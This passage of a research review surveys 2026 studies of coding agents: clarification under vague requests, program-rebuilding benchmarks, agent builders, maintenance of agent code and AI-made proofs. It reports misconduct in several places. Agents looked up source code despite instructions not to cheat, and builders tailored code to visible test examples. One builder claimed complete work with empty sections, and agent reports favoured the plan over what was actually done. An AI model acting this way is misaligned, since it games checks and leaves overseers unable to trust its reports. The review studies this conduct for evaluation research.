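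The strategy also depends on exact rules and an interpreter that reveals mistakes immediately. Each language in the experiment had both, but a company's internal configuration language might have neither. The languages also weren't completely new to the models. Brainfuck is famous among programmers, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out earlier exposure. They propose repeating the experiment in a newly invented language, for which an agent could not have seen a generator. If that language were easy for people to use, the experiment would also answer the objection that Brainfuck is simply hard.

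## By mid-2026: what models do with vague instructions

The Brainfuck exercises were hard to solve, but each one stated exactly what the program had to do. Any recent code model can write a login page, but a request such as "add a login page to my app" leaves many details unspecified.

A model that doesn't ask for clarification has to fill each of these gaps itself. Its training has made some continuations more likely than others, so it usually makes a choice that was common in similar programs and adjusts it to fit the app's existing files. The result looks like the work of a programmer who understood what the user needed, unless the user wanted something other than the usual choice.

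Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, made four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 short Python exercises. In one example, the function must remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers and keep the rest in order. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that keeps the first copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], while a program that drops every number that appears more than once returns [1, 3, 5]. Models often wrote incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous wording several times. A model with a settled interpretation would not do this, so at least some of the time, models choose between possible readings in a way that is closer to a weighted random draw.

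An earlier method, *ClarifyGPT* (2023), uses this inconsistency. It has a model write several programs for one request, runs them on the same inputs and asks the user a question if the outputs differ. It can't detect a gap that the model always fills in the same way. Another exercise from Yang and colleagues calls for "the product of the digits" of a number, although the original exercise specified only the odd digits. For 3526, the product of all the digits is 180 and the product of the odd digits is 15. Almost anyone would multiply all four digits, so the programs would probably agree and ClarifyGPT wouldn't ask a question.

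### The arithmetic of unstated choices

Suppose a request leaves three choices open, and the model guesses what the user wants 80% of the time for each. If the choices are independent, the chance that all three guesses are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. Asking the user about one of them raises the chance to 0.8², or 64%. With ten open choices and no questions, the chance is 11%.

Which question the model asks also matters. If its guesses about three choices are right 95%, 80% and 50% of the time, all three will be right in 38% of cases. Asking about the first choice raises that to 40%, while asking about the third raises it to 76%.

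In practice, unstated choices are often related. A hospital that needs badge logins probably also needs unusual time limits. In the extreme case, 80% of users want the usual thing on every point and 20% want something unusual on every point. The same model would satisfy the first group completely and get every point wrong for the second. This may be one reason experienced people disagree so strongly about how well code models understand them.

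### Taking details out of clear tasks

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) published an early study of such misunderstandings, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*. They gave 120 students who had finished one introductory programming course 8 problems each, from a set of 48 at that level. The students saw only inputs and expected outputs, so they had no description to copy. They described the function in words, a code model wrote it, and automatic tests checked the result. If the code failed, they could edit the description and try again. Students struggled with both writing and editing the descriptions. The paper also cites earlier work in which Codex did remarkably well on introductory exercises, which suggests that the problems themselves were not the main obstacle.

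Later studies tested this more directly by starting with a clear task and removing information. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o reduce each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a vague summary. They then compared three settings:

- **Full:** the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** the agent received only the summary.
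- **Interaction:** the agent received the summary and had to question a simulated user, a model with access to the full issue and the names of the files to change.

All six models solved significantly more issues with questions than without, and significantly more again with the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages overstate how much of the lost performance the answers restored, because they include issues that an agent could solve from the summary alone. If an agent solved 60 issues with full information, 40 with the summary alone and 54 with questions, it would reach 90% of its full-information score but recover only 14 of the 20 lost solutions.

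Models may also have filled some gaps from memory. One summary left out the correct rule for interpreting two-digit years in web dates. Qwen 3 Coder reasoned from what it knew of internet standards and Unix conventions, and chose the correct rule. It may have worked the rule out or remembered the published fix, and we can't tell which because SWE-bench Verified is so contaminated.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed smaller pieces of information. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details (1.65 on average) from each of 419 contest problems and recorded a question and answer for each deletion. At every turn, a model could either ask one question or write the program. If its question matched a recorded one, it received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous.

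| Model | Solved, complete problem | Solved, details missing but questions allowed | Questions asked per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |

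Most models asked too few questions, and reasoning at length did not make Claude ask more. Gemini asked the most, but many of its questions were about the wrong things. When one detail was missing, it asked the right question 27% of the time. When two were missing, it found both 8% of the time, close to the roughly 7% expected if it found each independently.

When Fang and colleagues gave models the recorded questions and answers at the start, scores rose to slightly below those for the complete problems. The models could therefore use the missing details but usually failed to ask for them.

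Two of the paper's own examples complicate this conclusion, because the remaining text still contained the information. One problem begins with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, even though the problem's first sentence still described the 100 cards. In the other example, they deleted a sample answer. The problem still asked for a shortest palindrome, but the model's program produced a longer one than necessary. The deleted text was a useful reminder in both cases, but the model failed because it misread what was left.

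### Missing information or missing ability

Restoring the missing details helps separate two causes of failure. If H is the success rate without them and F is the success rate with them, then

share of failures due to missing information = (F − H) / (1 − H).

The remaining failures happen even with full information, so they point to a lack of ability, provided that the tests are fair.

The best data for this calculation come from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Another model plays the client and answers the agent's questions using the complete requirements. The agent must finish asking before it starts to code, and it passes only if its software passes every test. For two models, the researchers also tried allowing no questions and supplying all the requirements at the start.

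| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | All requirements supplied | Failures due to missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 69% |

By this measure, missing information caused about 70% of the failures in the first column. That column is low partly because the tests require details that even an expert could not guess without speaking to the client, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. The gap between the second and third columns is more informative about the models. By asking questions, Luna recovered 62% of the performance it had lost to the missing requirements, and GLM recovered 52%.

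A model given complete requirements can still fail because it misunderstands them or because it can't build what they describe. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues tested nine models. After each agent finished talking to the client, it answered questions about the requirements in a separate run. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that were initially hidden but that the client had fully explained. For 6.1 to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the test for it. These failures are good evidence of missing ability, because the agent understood the requirement.

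Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found an even larger gap on tasks with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. Given three attempts at each database question, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 90.7% with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. These figures do not measure how often ordinary vague requests fail, because the researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never pass by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every problem detail to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four such details would resolve all four 13% of the time.

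These results support the missing-context account that a LessWrong commenter offered in reply to Howard. In the Brainfuck experiment, by contrast, a written explanation barely helped the weaker agents. The new results don't rule out recombination, because the restored details mostly describe ordinary software with familiar parts. None of these studies systematically compared ordinary requirements with unusual ones of equal difficulty, as the badge-login example would require.

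### Complying instead of investigating

An agent can sometimes find missing information without asking anyone. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied 163 real changes to Python and Java projects and listed the requirements that the original requests left unstated. One request was about the program OpenRefine wrongly removing spaces when importing tab-separated files. It left unstated that imports of comma-separated files should stay the same. An engineer could infer this from the existing code, since both kinds of import shared some of it.

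The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. In 24.5 to 46.0% of runs, the agent failed mainly because it had not inferred an unstated requirement. This range may overstate how often the agents were at fault, because the researchers used the finished human fix to help identify the requirements, and some of those requirements may have been impossible to infer beforehand.

ezyang suggests that agents don't investigate more partly because people expect an assistant to comply, a third cause of failure besides missing information and missing ability. If someone asks for a command-line calculator, it would be absurd for the assistant to also build automated tests, crash reports and usage tracking, unless the user plans to release the calculator to the public, in which case leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer finds out which situation applies. But a user who wants a helpful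 assistant may be annoyed by questions about partner teams and company priorities, so even a model capable of such work may not be asked to do it.

If this is right, changing the instructions should change how often models ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. One prompt merely allowed questions, while another stressed that success depended on asking them.

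| Model | Asked nothing about a vague issue: questions allowed | Questions stressed | Asked about a complete issue: questions allowed | Questions stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling vague issues from complete ones, so it had some ability to do so that it did not use by default. Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen never asked questions under either prompt, but it could form them, since it asked roughly six useful ones per issue when the researchers required questions.

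Training can also change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask relevant questions that a user can answer. This model matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse.

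The program around the model also affects which questions it asks. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change what the code does. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than the agent programs Claude Code and OpenHands.

These results show that whether a model asks for clarification is partly a habit that prompts, training and harnesses can change. They don't show that training models to comply created the habit of not asking, because reinforcement learning on tests could have the same effect. A typical task in that training has no user to consult, and a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a careful question. Comparing versions of a model saved before and after each training stage could separate these explanations.

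The habit is hardest to notice when an agent finishes the job but breaks an unstated rule. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. They ran five models in four harnesses and counted a run as successful only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original rules.

| What the request left out | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
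|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why a finished result is poor evidence that a model understood the request. Agents completed as many tasks without the rules as with them, so someone who checked only the output would have seen no difference. The row is not a fair measure of competence, since an agent can't obey a rule it has no way of knowing. Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in about 10% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth.

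### Whether a written plan helps

In principle, a written plan can help with a vague request by showing the user the model's guesses. If the plan for the login page lists "email addresses, 30-day sessions, anyone can register", the user can correct all three choices in one reply. In the earlier example, a user who checked every choice would raise the chance of getting all three right from 51% to nearly 100%. Because the improvement comes from the user's reply, a plan would not help in this way if nobody read it or if it listed only "build the form, then test it".

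The largest controlled study of plans concerns the second kind. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of four models on software repairs. The standard plan in the prompt told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it and check the fix. In other versions, the researchers removed the plan, left out a step, added steps, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

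They scored how closely each run followed its plan by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root. The numbers measured how many of the planned steps the agent carried out, how many came in the right order, and whether it did other kinds of work. An agent that did all four steps and nothing else, but tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code, would score

(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91.

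All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was substantial for DeepSeek-R1 but small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely followed the same workflow anyway. Repeating the plan improved success rates for all four, which suggests that agents partly lose track of it as a session gets longer.

The agents did not always follow the plan. When the researchers told them to fix the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems. Leaving a step out of the plan could hurt performance more than removing the whole plan, although some of DeepSeek-R1's losses came from badly formatted commands. In some runs, an agent given the standard plan wrote a faulty test for the bug and kept changing its code to pass it, while the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug.

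This is evidence that written plans affect what agents do, and that agents also fall back on workflows learned in training. It does not show how well agents keep to plans they write themselves, or whether such plans help with vague requests, because the researchers supplied the plans and the issues were mostly clear.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. An agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions, which is not concerning by itself because a short summary has to leave most actions out. But the further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A user who approved a plan for the login page and later read only the report could therefore miss that the agent had changed one of the agreed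 choices.

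## April to December 2026: unfamiliar engineering tasks

More detail can fix a vague request, but hardly anyone can write down everything a large program should do. In 2026 two groups of researchers avoided this problem by giving agents a working copy of the program they had to build. An agent could then find out how the program should treat an empty file by running the copy on one.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

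*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used 200 open-source projects, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video converter FFmpeg. For each project, an agent received the finished program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agent could run the program but not read it, and had to write its own version in any language. Hidden tests then compared the behaviour of the agent's version with the original's, including printed output and changes to files.

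None of the nine models tested reproduced any program completely. The table shows how often five of them came close, meaning they passed at least 95% of a project's tests.

| Model | Projects where it came close | Average calls to the model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
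| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Passing every test is hard because the median project has 770. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts (0.99⁷⁷⁰). This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because one bug can make dozens of tests fail together. Effort also varied a lot, and GPT 5.4's sixteen calls left little room to explore a program with many options, so its score may reflect too little investigation as much as poor programming.

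Any of these projects could have been in the training data. To make remembered code less useful, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required the models to use a different programming language from the original project's. The scores of the two Opus models fell noticeably, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The Opus models may have done worse because they had been recalling the original code, or because the new language was less suitable for the task. Models could also have translated remembered code into the new language, which is what Lattner thought Claude had done when it wrote the C compiler.

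The structure of the new programs is better evidence against recall. Models tended to put everything into one large file with long functions, while the median human project has 50 files. A model reproducing the original source would probably have reproduced some of its organisation too.

Agents sometimes used the original code when they could get it. In another version of the test, four models had internet access and instructions not to cheat. Nine judge models voted on whether each run had broken the rules. For three of the four models, the judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. These rates are rough because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks.

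Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a similar test with 25 programs, in which the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, developed it with METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Rein (2026) announced the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks. Unlike in ProgramBench, agents can score their code against some of the tests while they work. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so that a program that just lists the expected outputs will fail. The budgets are also much larger than ProgramBench's, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

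Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on a rarely used command. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the full benchmark with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. These scores predate stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

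Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. The benchmarks use different programs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but differences in spending and feedback probably explain much of the gap. The gotree run cost about 66 times as much as the model's average attempt at a ProgramBench project, and on ProgramBench the model had no tests to work towards.

The original programs in MirrorCode are public, so Epoch AI screened the models for signs that they had memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on others with them, the reverse of what the recall account predicts. However, well-known programs tend to be large as well as common in training data, so their difficulty could hide a benefit from memory. Epoch AI accepts that memory may have contributed to the scores but expects the models to do similarly well on code they have never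 seen.

Missing information can't easily explain the failures in either test, since models could learn almost anything about the original program's behaviour by running it. The failures were mostly on larger and more complex programs, and in ProgramBench different models largely struggled with the same projects. This fits the general ability account best. A supporter of the recombination account could still argue that models lacked some part they needed for FFmpeg, but would have to identify that part.

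### Programs that plan for robots

In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, from September 2026, agents wrote programs that had to work out plans. This differs from rebuilding a program, where the result only has to match one that already exists.

Task and motion planning combines the choice of steps with the physics of carrying them out. For example, a robot taking a tin from the back of a crowded shelf must decide which other tins to move first, and that depends on how far its arm can reach, whether its hand fits between two tins and where there is room to put things down. In Blocksworld, by contrast, a block either has something on top or it doesn't. "Generalized" means that one program must handle many arrangements, including new ones.

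*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-6 Astra, in 28 simulated environments. Each agent received a description of the task and access to the simulator, and decided for itself how to experiment within a fixed budget. The environments contained more objects than the original benchmark had tested. Planners built by human engineers were available for 16 of the environments and succeeded 47% of the time on average. The agents' programs succeeded between 56% and 95% of the time, depending on the agent.

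This tests planning more directly than asking a chatbot for a list of steps, because the finished program has to find a plan for each new arrangement. A stored sequence of movements would fail if the tins were moved. The result is therefore hard to explain as recall of particular solutions, but easier to explain as recombination, since textbooks describe many ways to search for a plan and the agent could have combined one with ordinary geometry. Even so, the agent had to choose a method that suited the environment and make it work with more objects than usual.

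The comparison with human engineers may make the agents look better than they are, because the agents developed their programs for these very environments, while the hand-built planners may have been designed for fewer objects. All three agents also did better than programs that a model wrote in a single attempt without testing them, so much of their success must have come from experiments in the simulator, as it did with the Brainfuck interpreter and the C compiler's tests.

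### Two examples and six unseen cases

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also asked agents to write programs that would work on new cases, and the agents did very badly. The programs were themselves agents, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or extracting data from websites. The coding agent, which they call the builder, received a requirements document and two worked examples. It could submit drafts and receive scores and comments based on those examples. The finished program was then tested on six hidden cases, including on requirements that the document stated but neither example covered.

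Ten tasks asked for a new agent and ten for additions to an existing one. In five more, the builder had to improve a working agent's score, J, on an established benchmark. For these, the measure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the builder covered:

gap closed = (J after − J before) / (100 − J before).

For example, an improvement from 60 to 62 closes 5% of the gap. All five builders in the main comparison worked in the Codex harness.

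| Builder | New agents, out of 100 | Additions, out of 100 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

In 11 of the 50 attempts at new agents, the builder reached at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code.

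Part of this gap comes from the test's design. Two examples cover only a small part of the requirements, so a product can do well on them with most of the work undone. The average score of 9.9 also includes many runs that earned nothing, so it doesn't mean that the agents did a tenth of each job. Of the 270 hidden runs of new agents that the researchers traced, 58% earned nothing because they failed a basic check, nearly always by stopping with an error or running out of time.

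The optimisation tasks give cleaner evidence that builders fitted their work to the examples, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The selected versions gained 13.1 points on average on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some difference is normal when versions are selected for their scores on the visible cases, but in 14 of the 25 attempts, the researchers found code tailored to what the builder had seen. On PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agent looked for keywords in each task and followed a prepared script for that category. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

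Missing context is a poor explanation here, since the document stated what the hidden cases tested. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts at additions, the comments during development even named a broken requirement that the final version still broke. Recombination would explain a product that resembles familiar agents but lacks an unusual feature, though not why a builder would write scripts for two or three visible categories. Reinforcement learning on tests might explain the scripts, because it rewards whatever passes the available checks, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how training had shaped this behaviour.

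Many of the products looked better than they were. A judge model scored the new agents' source code without running it. Excluding Qwen's, agents that later scored zero on the hidden cases received 44.2 for their code, and the others received 45.8. One addition to a documentation tool passed all the basic checks but left four of its five required sections empty in every hidden case, while reporting that its work was complete. The builders' final reports were mostly accurate, but 6 of the 42 on new agents contained claims that the builder's records contradicted.

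These products fit Howard's description of designs that resemble what he asked for only on the surface. His explanation, that the request was outside the training data, is hard to apply here. Agents that extract data from web pages are not a new idea, and the researchers based the new-agent tasks on existing open-source projects. A simpler explanation is that the products had many parts that needed to work together, and the builders tested too few of the combinations.

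Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions on two tasks, with three builds for each. With no examples, the PDF translator scored 0 and a program for making slides scored 4.2. With two examples, they scored 34.3 and 33.5. Two more examples didn't help the translator, and the slide program's score fell to 15.2. The first examples may have helped mainly by showing what form the output should take. In a separate comparison, giving the builder a ready-made design lowered the slide program's score from 29.6 to 7.4. The translator's score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 when the builder was told to write more tests of its own, but that difference is within the normal variation between builds.

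Only three attempts at new agents scored above 50. Two were for agents that prove theorems and one was for an agent that repairs bugs. Those agents can presumably check their own answers with a proof checker or a set of tests, which an agent that writes a research report cannot. They are among the most common kinds of agent in published research, so familiarity could also explain the scores.

### Familiar repairs with unfamiliar tools

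In most of these tests, the unusual tasks were also harder than ordinary ones. One comparison in *Orchard*, a study of how to train coding agents, comes much closer to holding difficulty fixed. It runs agents on the same SWE-bench Verified repairs and changes only the harness.

*Orchard* (2026) reports that OpenSWE-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62.4% of the repairs in the harness its developers used to train it. It solved 54.9% in a second harness and 3.6% in a third, which it had never encountered. Another model, Scale-SWE, solved 64.0% in its own harness and produced no valid output in any other.

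Both the recall and the recombination accounts predict this sudden drop, but it probably didn't happen because the models needed a remembered fix. They saw the same bugs in the same projects, and their knowledge of Python can't have disappeared. More likely, they had learned to work through one set of commands and couldn't carry out the same steps with another. A skill can therefore generalize across bugs and still depend on a specific set of commands.

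Training on more varied tools reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Orchard*'s own model kept more of its ability in the unfamiliar harness but still lost a substantial part. The large commercial models in *AgentSWE* were less affected by a change of harness. On the PDF task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex (its developer's harness), 42.8 in OpenCode (an outside harness) and 0 in a third harness. It made only one attempt in each, so chance could account for much of the spread.

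### Building on an agent's own code

Nearly every benchmark starts from code that people wrote. In real projects, agents increasingly have to extend code that they or other agents wrote earlier, and to deal with any weaknesses in it.

Two studies measured this by giving agents the same task to build on different earlier work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduces CodeThread, which splits an existing benchmark task into two changes, the second of which depends on the first. An agent attempts the second change twice, once on top of a human-written version of the first change and once on top of an agent-written version. Agents failed more often when they built on agent code, with differences of up to 13.1%.

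*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) extends the idea to longer sequences in a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It runs each later task from the developers' version of the project and from the agent's own, so the cost of the agent's earlier work is

success from the developers' version − success from the agent's version.

The researchers first confirmed that the developers' version passed all the accumulated tests after every change, so old faults in the human code can't explain a difference. They conclude that evaluations that start from human code overstate what agents can sustain when working on their own.

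SWE-Maintain attributes the gap to behaviour that was already broken when the later task began, not to untidy code. Untidy code can still be unpleasant to extend, as ProgramBench's huge files would be for anyone. But suppose an agent writes neat code that limits wrong passwords on the login page and doesn't reset the counter after a successful login. A month later, another agent adds a page that shows users their recent logins, and its work fails a test because half the test accounts are locked.

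Small faults of this kind accumulate. If each change had a 5% chance of breaking something that later work needed, the chance that 20 changes in a row broke nothing would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Carlini had also seen new features often break old ones towards the end of the compiler project.

The four accounts barely address this result, because they concern distance from the training data. An agent's own code is, if anything, more familiar to the model than a human stranger's code. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of failure, agents should be able to extend their own code more easily. Better tests after each change should help more than the rule about shorter functions that a critic of untidy code would suggest.

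### A research group's own work

Epoch AI wanted to know how models would do at the jobs its own staff do, many of which no automatic test can grade. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

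Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

The graders held the model's work to the same requirements as an employee's, and the score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65%. They warn that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

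In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. That 17-point difference didn't show up in Epoch's general index of benchmark results, where the two leading models were roughly level and Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

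Hong found that models working on the research tasks repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The recombination account predicts that models will reuse existing ideas, but the other faults seem to have different causes. A model that stops at its first attempt may well be able to produce something better, just as GPT 5.4 might have rebuilt more programs if it hadn't stopped after 16 calls. If a model prefers its own work to something better, asking it to review and improve what it wrote may not help much.

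In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Language models are well known to stop at length limits, and GPT-6 Astra had all the evidence it needed to identify the problem. But it did not treat the surprising result as a possible sign of a mistake in the set-up.

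In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic using many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. This task is close to the badge-login test, because the model received a good description of what the user wanted, in the form of examples. Missing context can explain the failure only if the examples left out something important, such as the chart's intended message. A simple chart also does not seem to require any part that the training data lacked. Hong and colleagues observe more generally that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

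The range of tasks that models can do is growing quickly. Epoch dropped making a basic chart from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about six weeks.

### New proofs and a new attack

The strongest claim in the dispute is that language models cannot go beyond their training data. By late 2026, several results contradicted this claim, taken literally, because models had solved problems that nobody had solved before.

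Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. In the same month, an OpenAI model produced a proof in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, passed, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed it.

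At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results by an internal Claude model. Lattice systems rely on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. A panel of cryptographers judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, but expected it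 to improve.

Recall can't explain these results, since there was no proof or attack to remember. They are recombination only in the sense that every new proof, including a human one, uses known definitions and theorems. The claim that models cannot go beyond their training data is therefore either false or, as the LessWrong critics had objected, too vague to predict any failure.

Howard's narrower claim, that models do badly at software designs unlike earlier ones, is harder to test with these results. A computer can often check whether a proof or a program works, which makes even rare successes useful. If a system finds a proof in only one attempt out of a thousand, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts, and Lean can identify which attempt worked. An engineer can use tests in the same way, as Carlini did with GCC, but only for the behaviour that the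 tests cover, and no existing program can determine which of 5,000 login pages suits a hospital ward.

Discoveries also reach the news because they succeeded, while benchmarks count failures too. A single new proof is enough to refute the claim that models can't produce one, but it is weak evidence of how often they can. That rate matters more to someone who needs a working program.

Models can also fail at unfamiliar tasks when the results are easy to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a technique for training AI. Epoch compared their attempts with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Success was easy to measure by how much the trained model improved. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method, although the agents'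 experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing Howard's claim about invention, and the result favours it. But the standard was high, because Epoch chose a method that had already worked, and most human research projects would also fall short of one chosen for its success. A single target method also can't show how models would do across the field. The compute needed for each experiment may matter too, since a model can try thousands of steps in a proof with the compute used by one training run.

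The tasks in *AM-Bench* were easy to get wrong because they had unstated rules, which agents broke. The new proofs and the attack had no such rules. A conjecture states everything that a proof must establish, and there is no client who expects a certain output format, no colleagues who will extend the work next month, and no house style. Someone still has to check that the Lean version of a problem matches what mathematicians mean by it. People did this for the Yang-Mills proof, but they had to check only one precise statement, which physicists and mathematicians had discussed for years.

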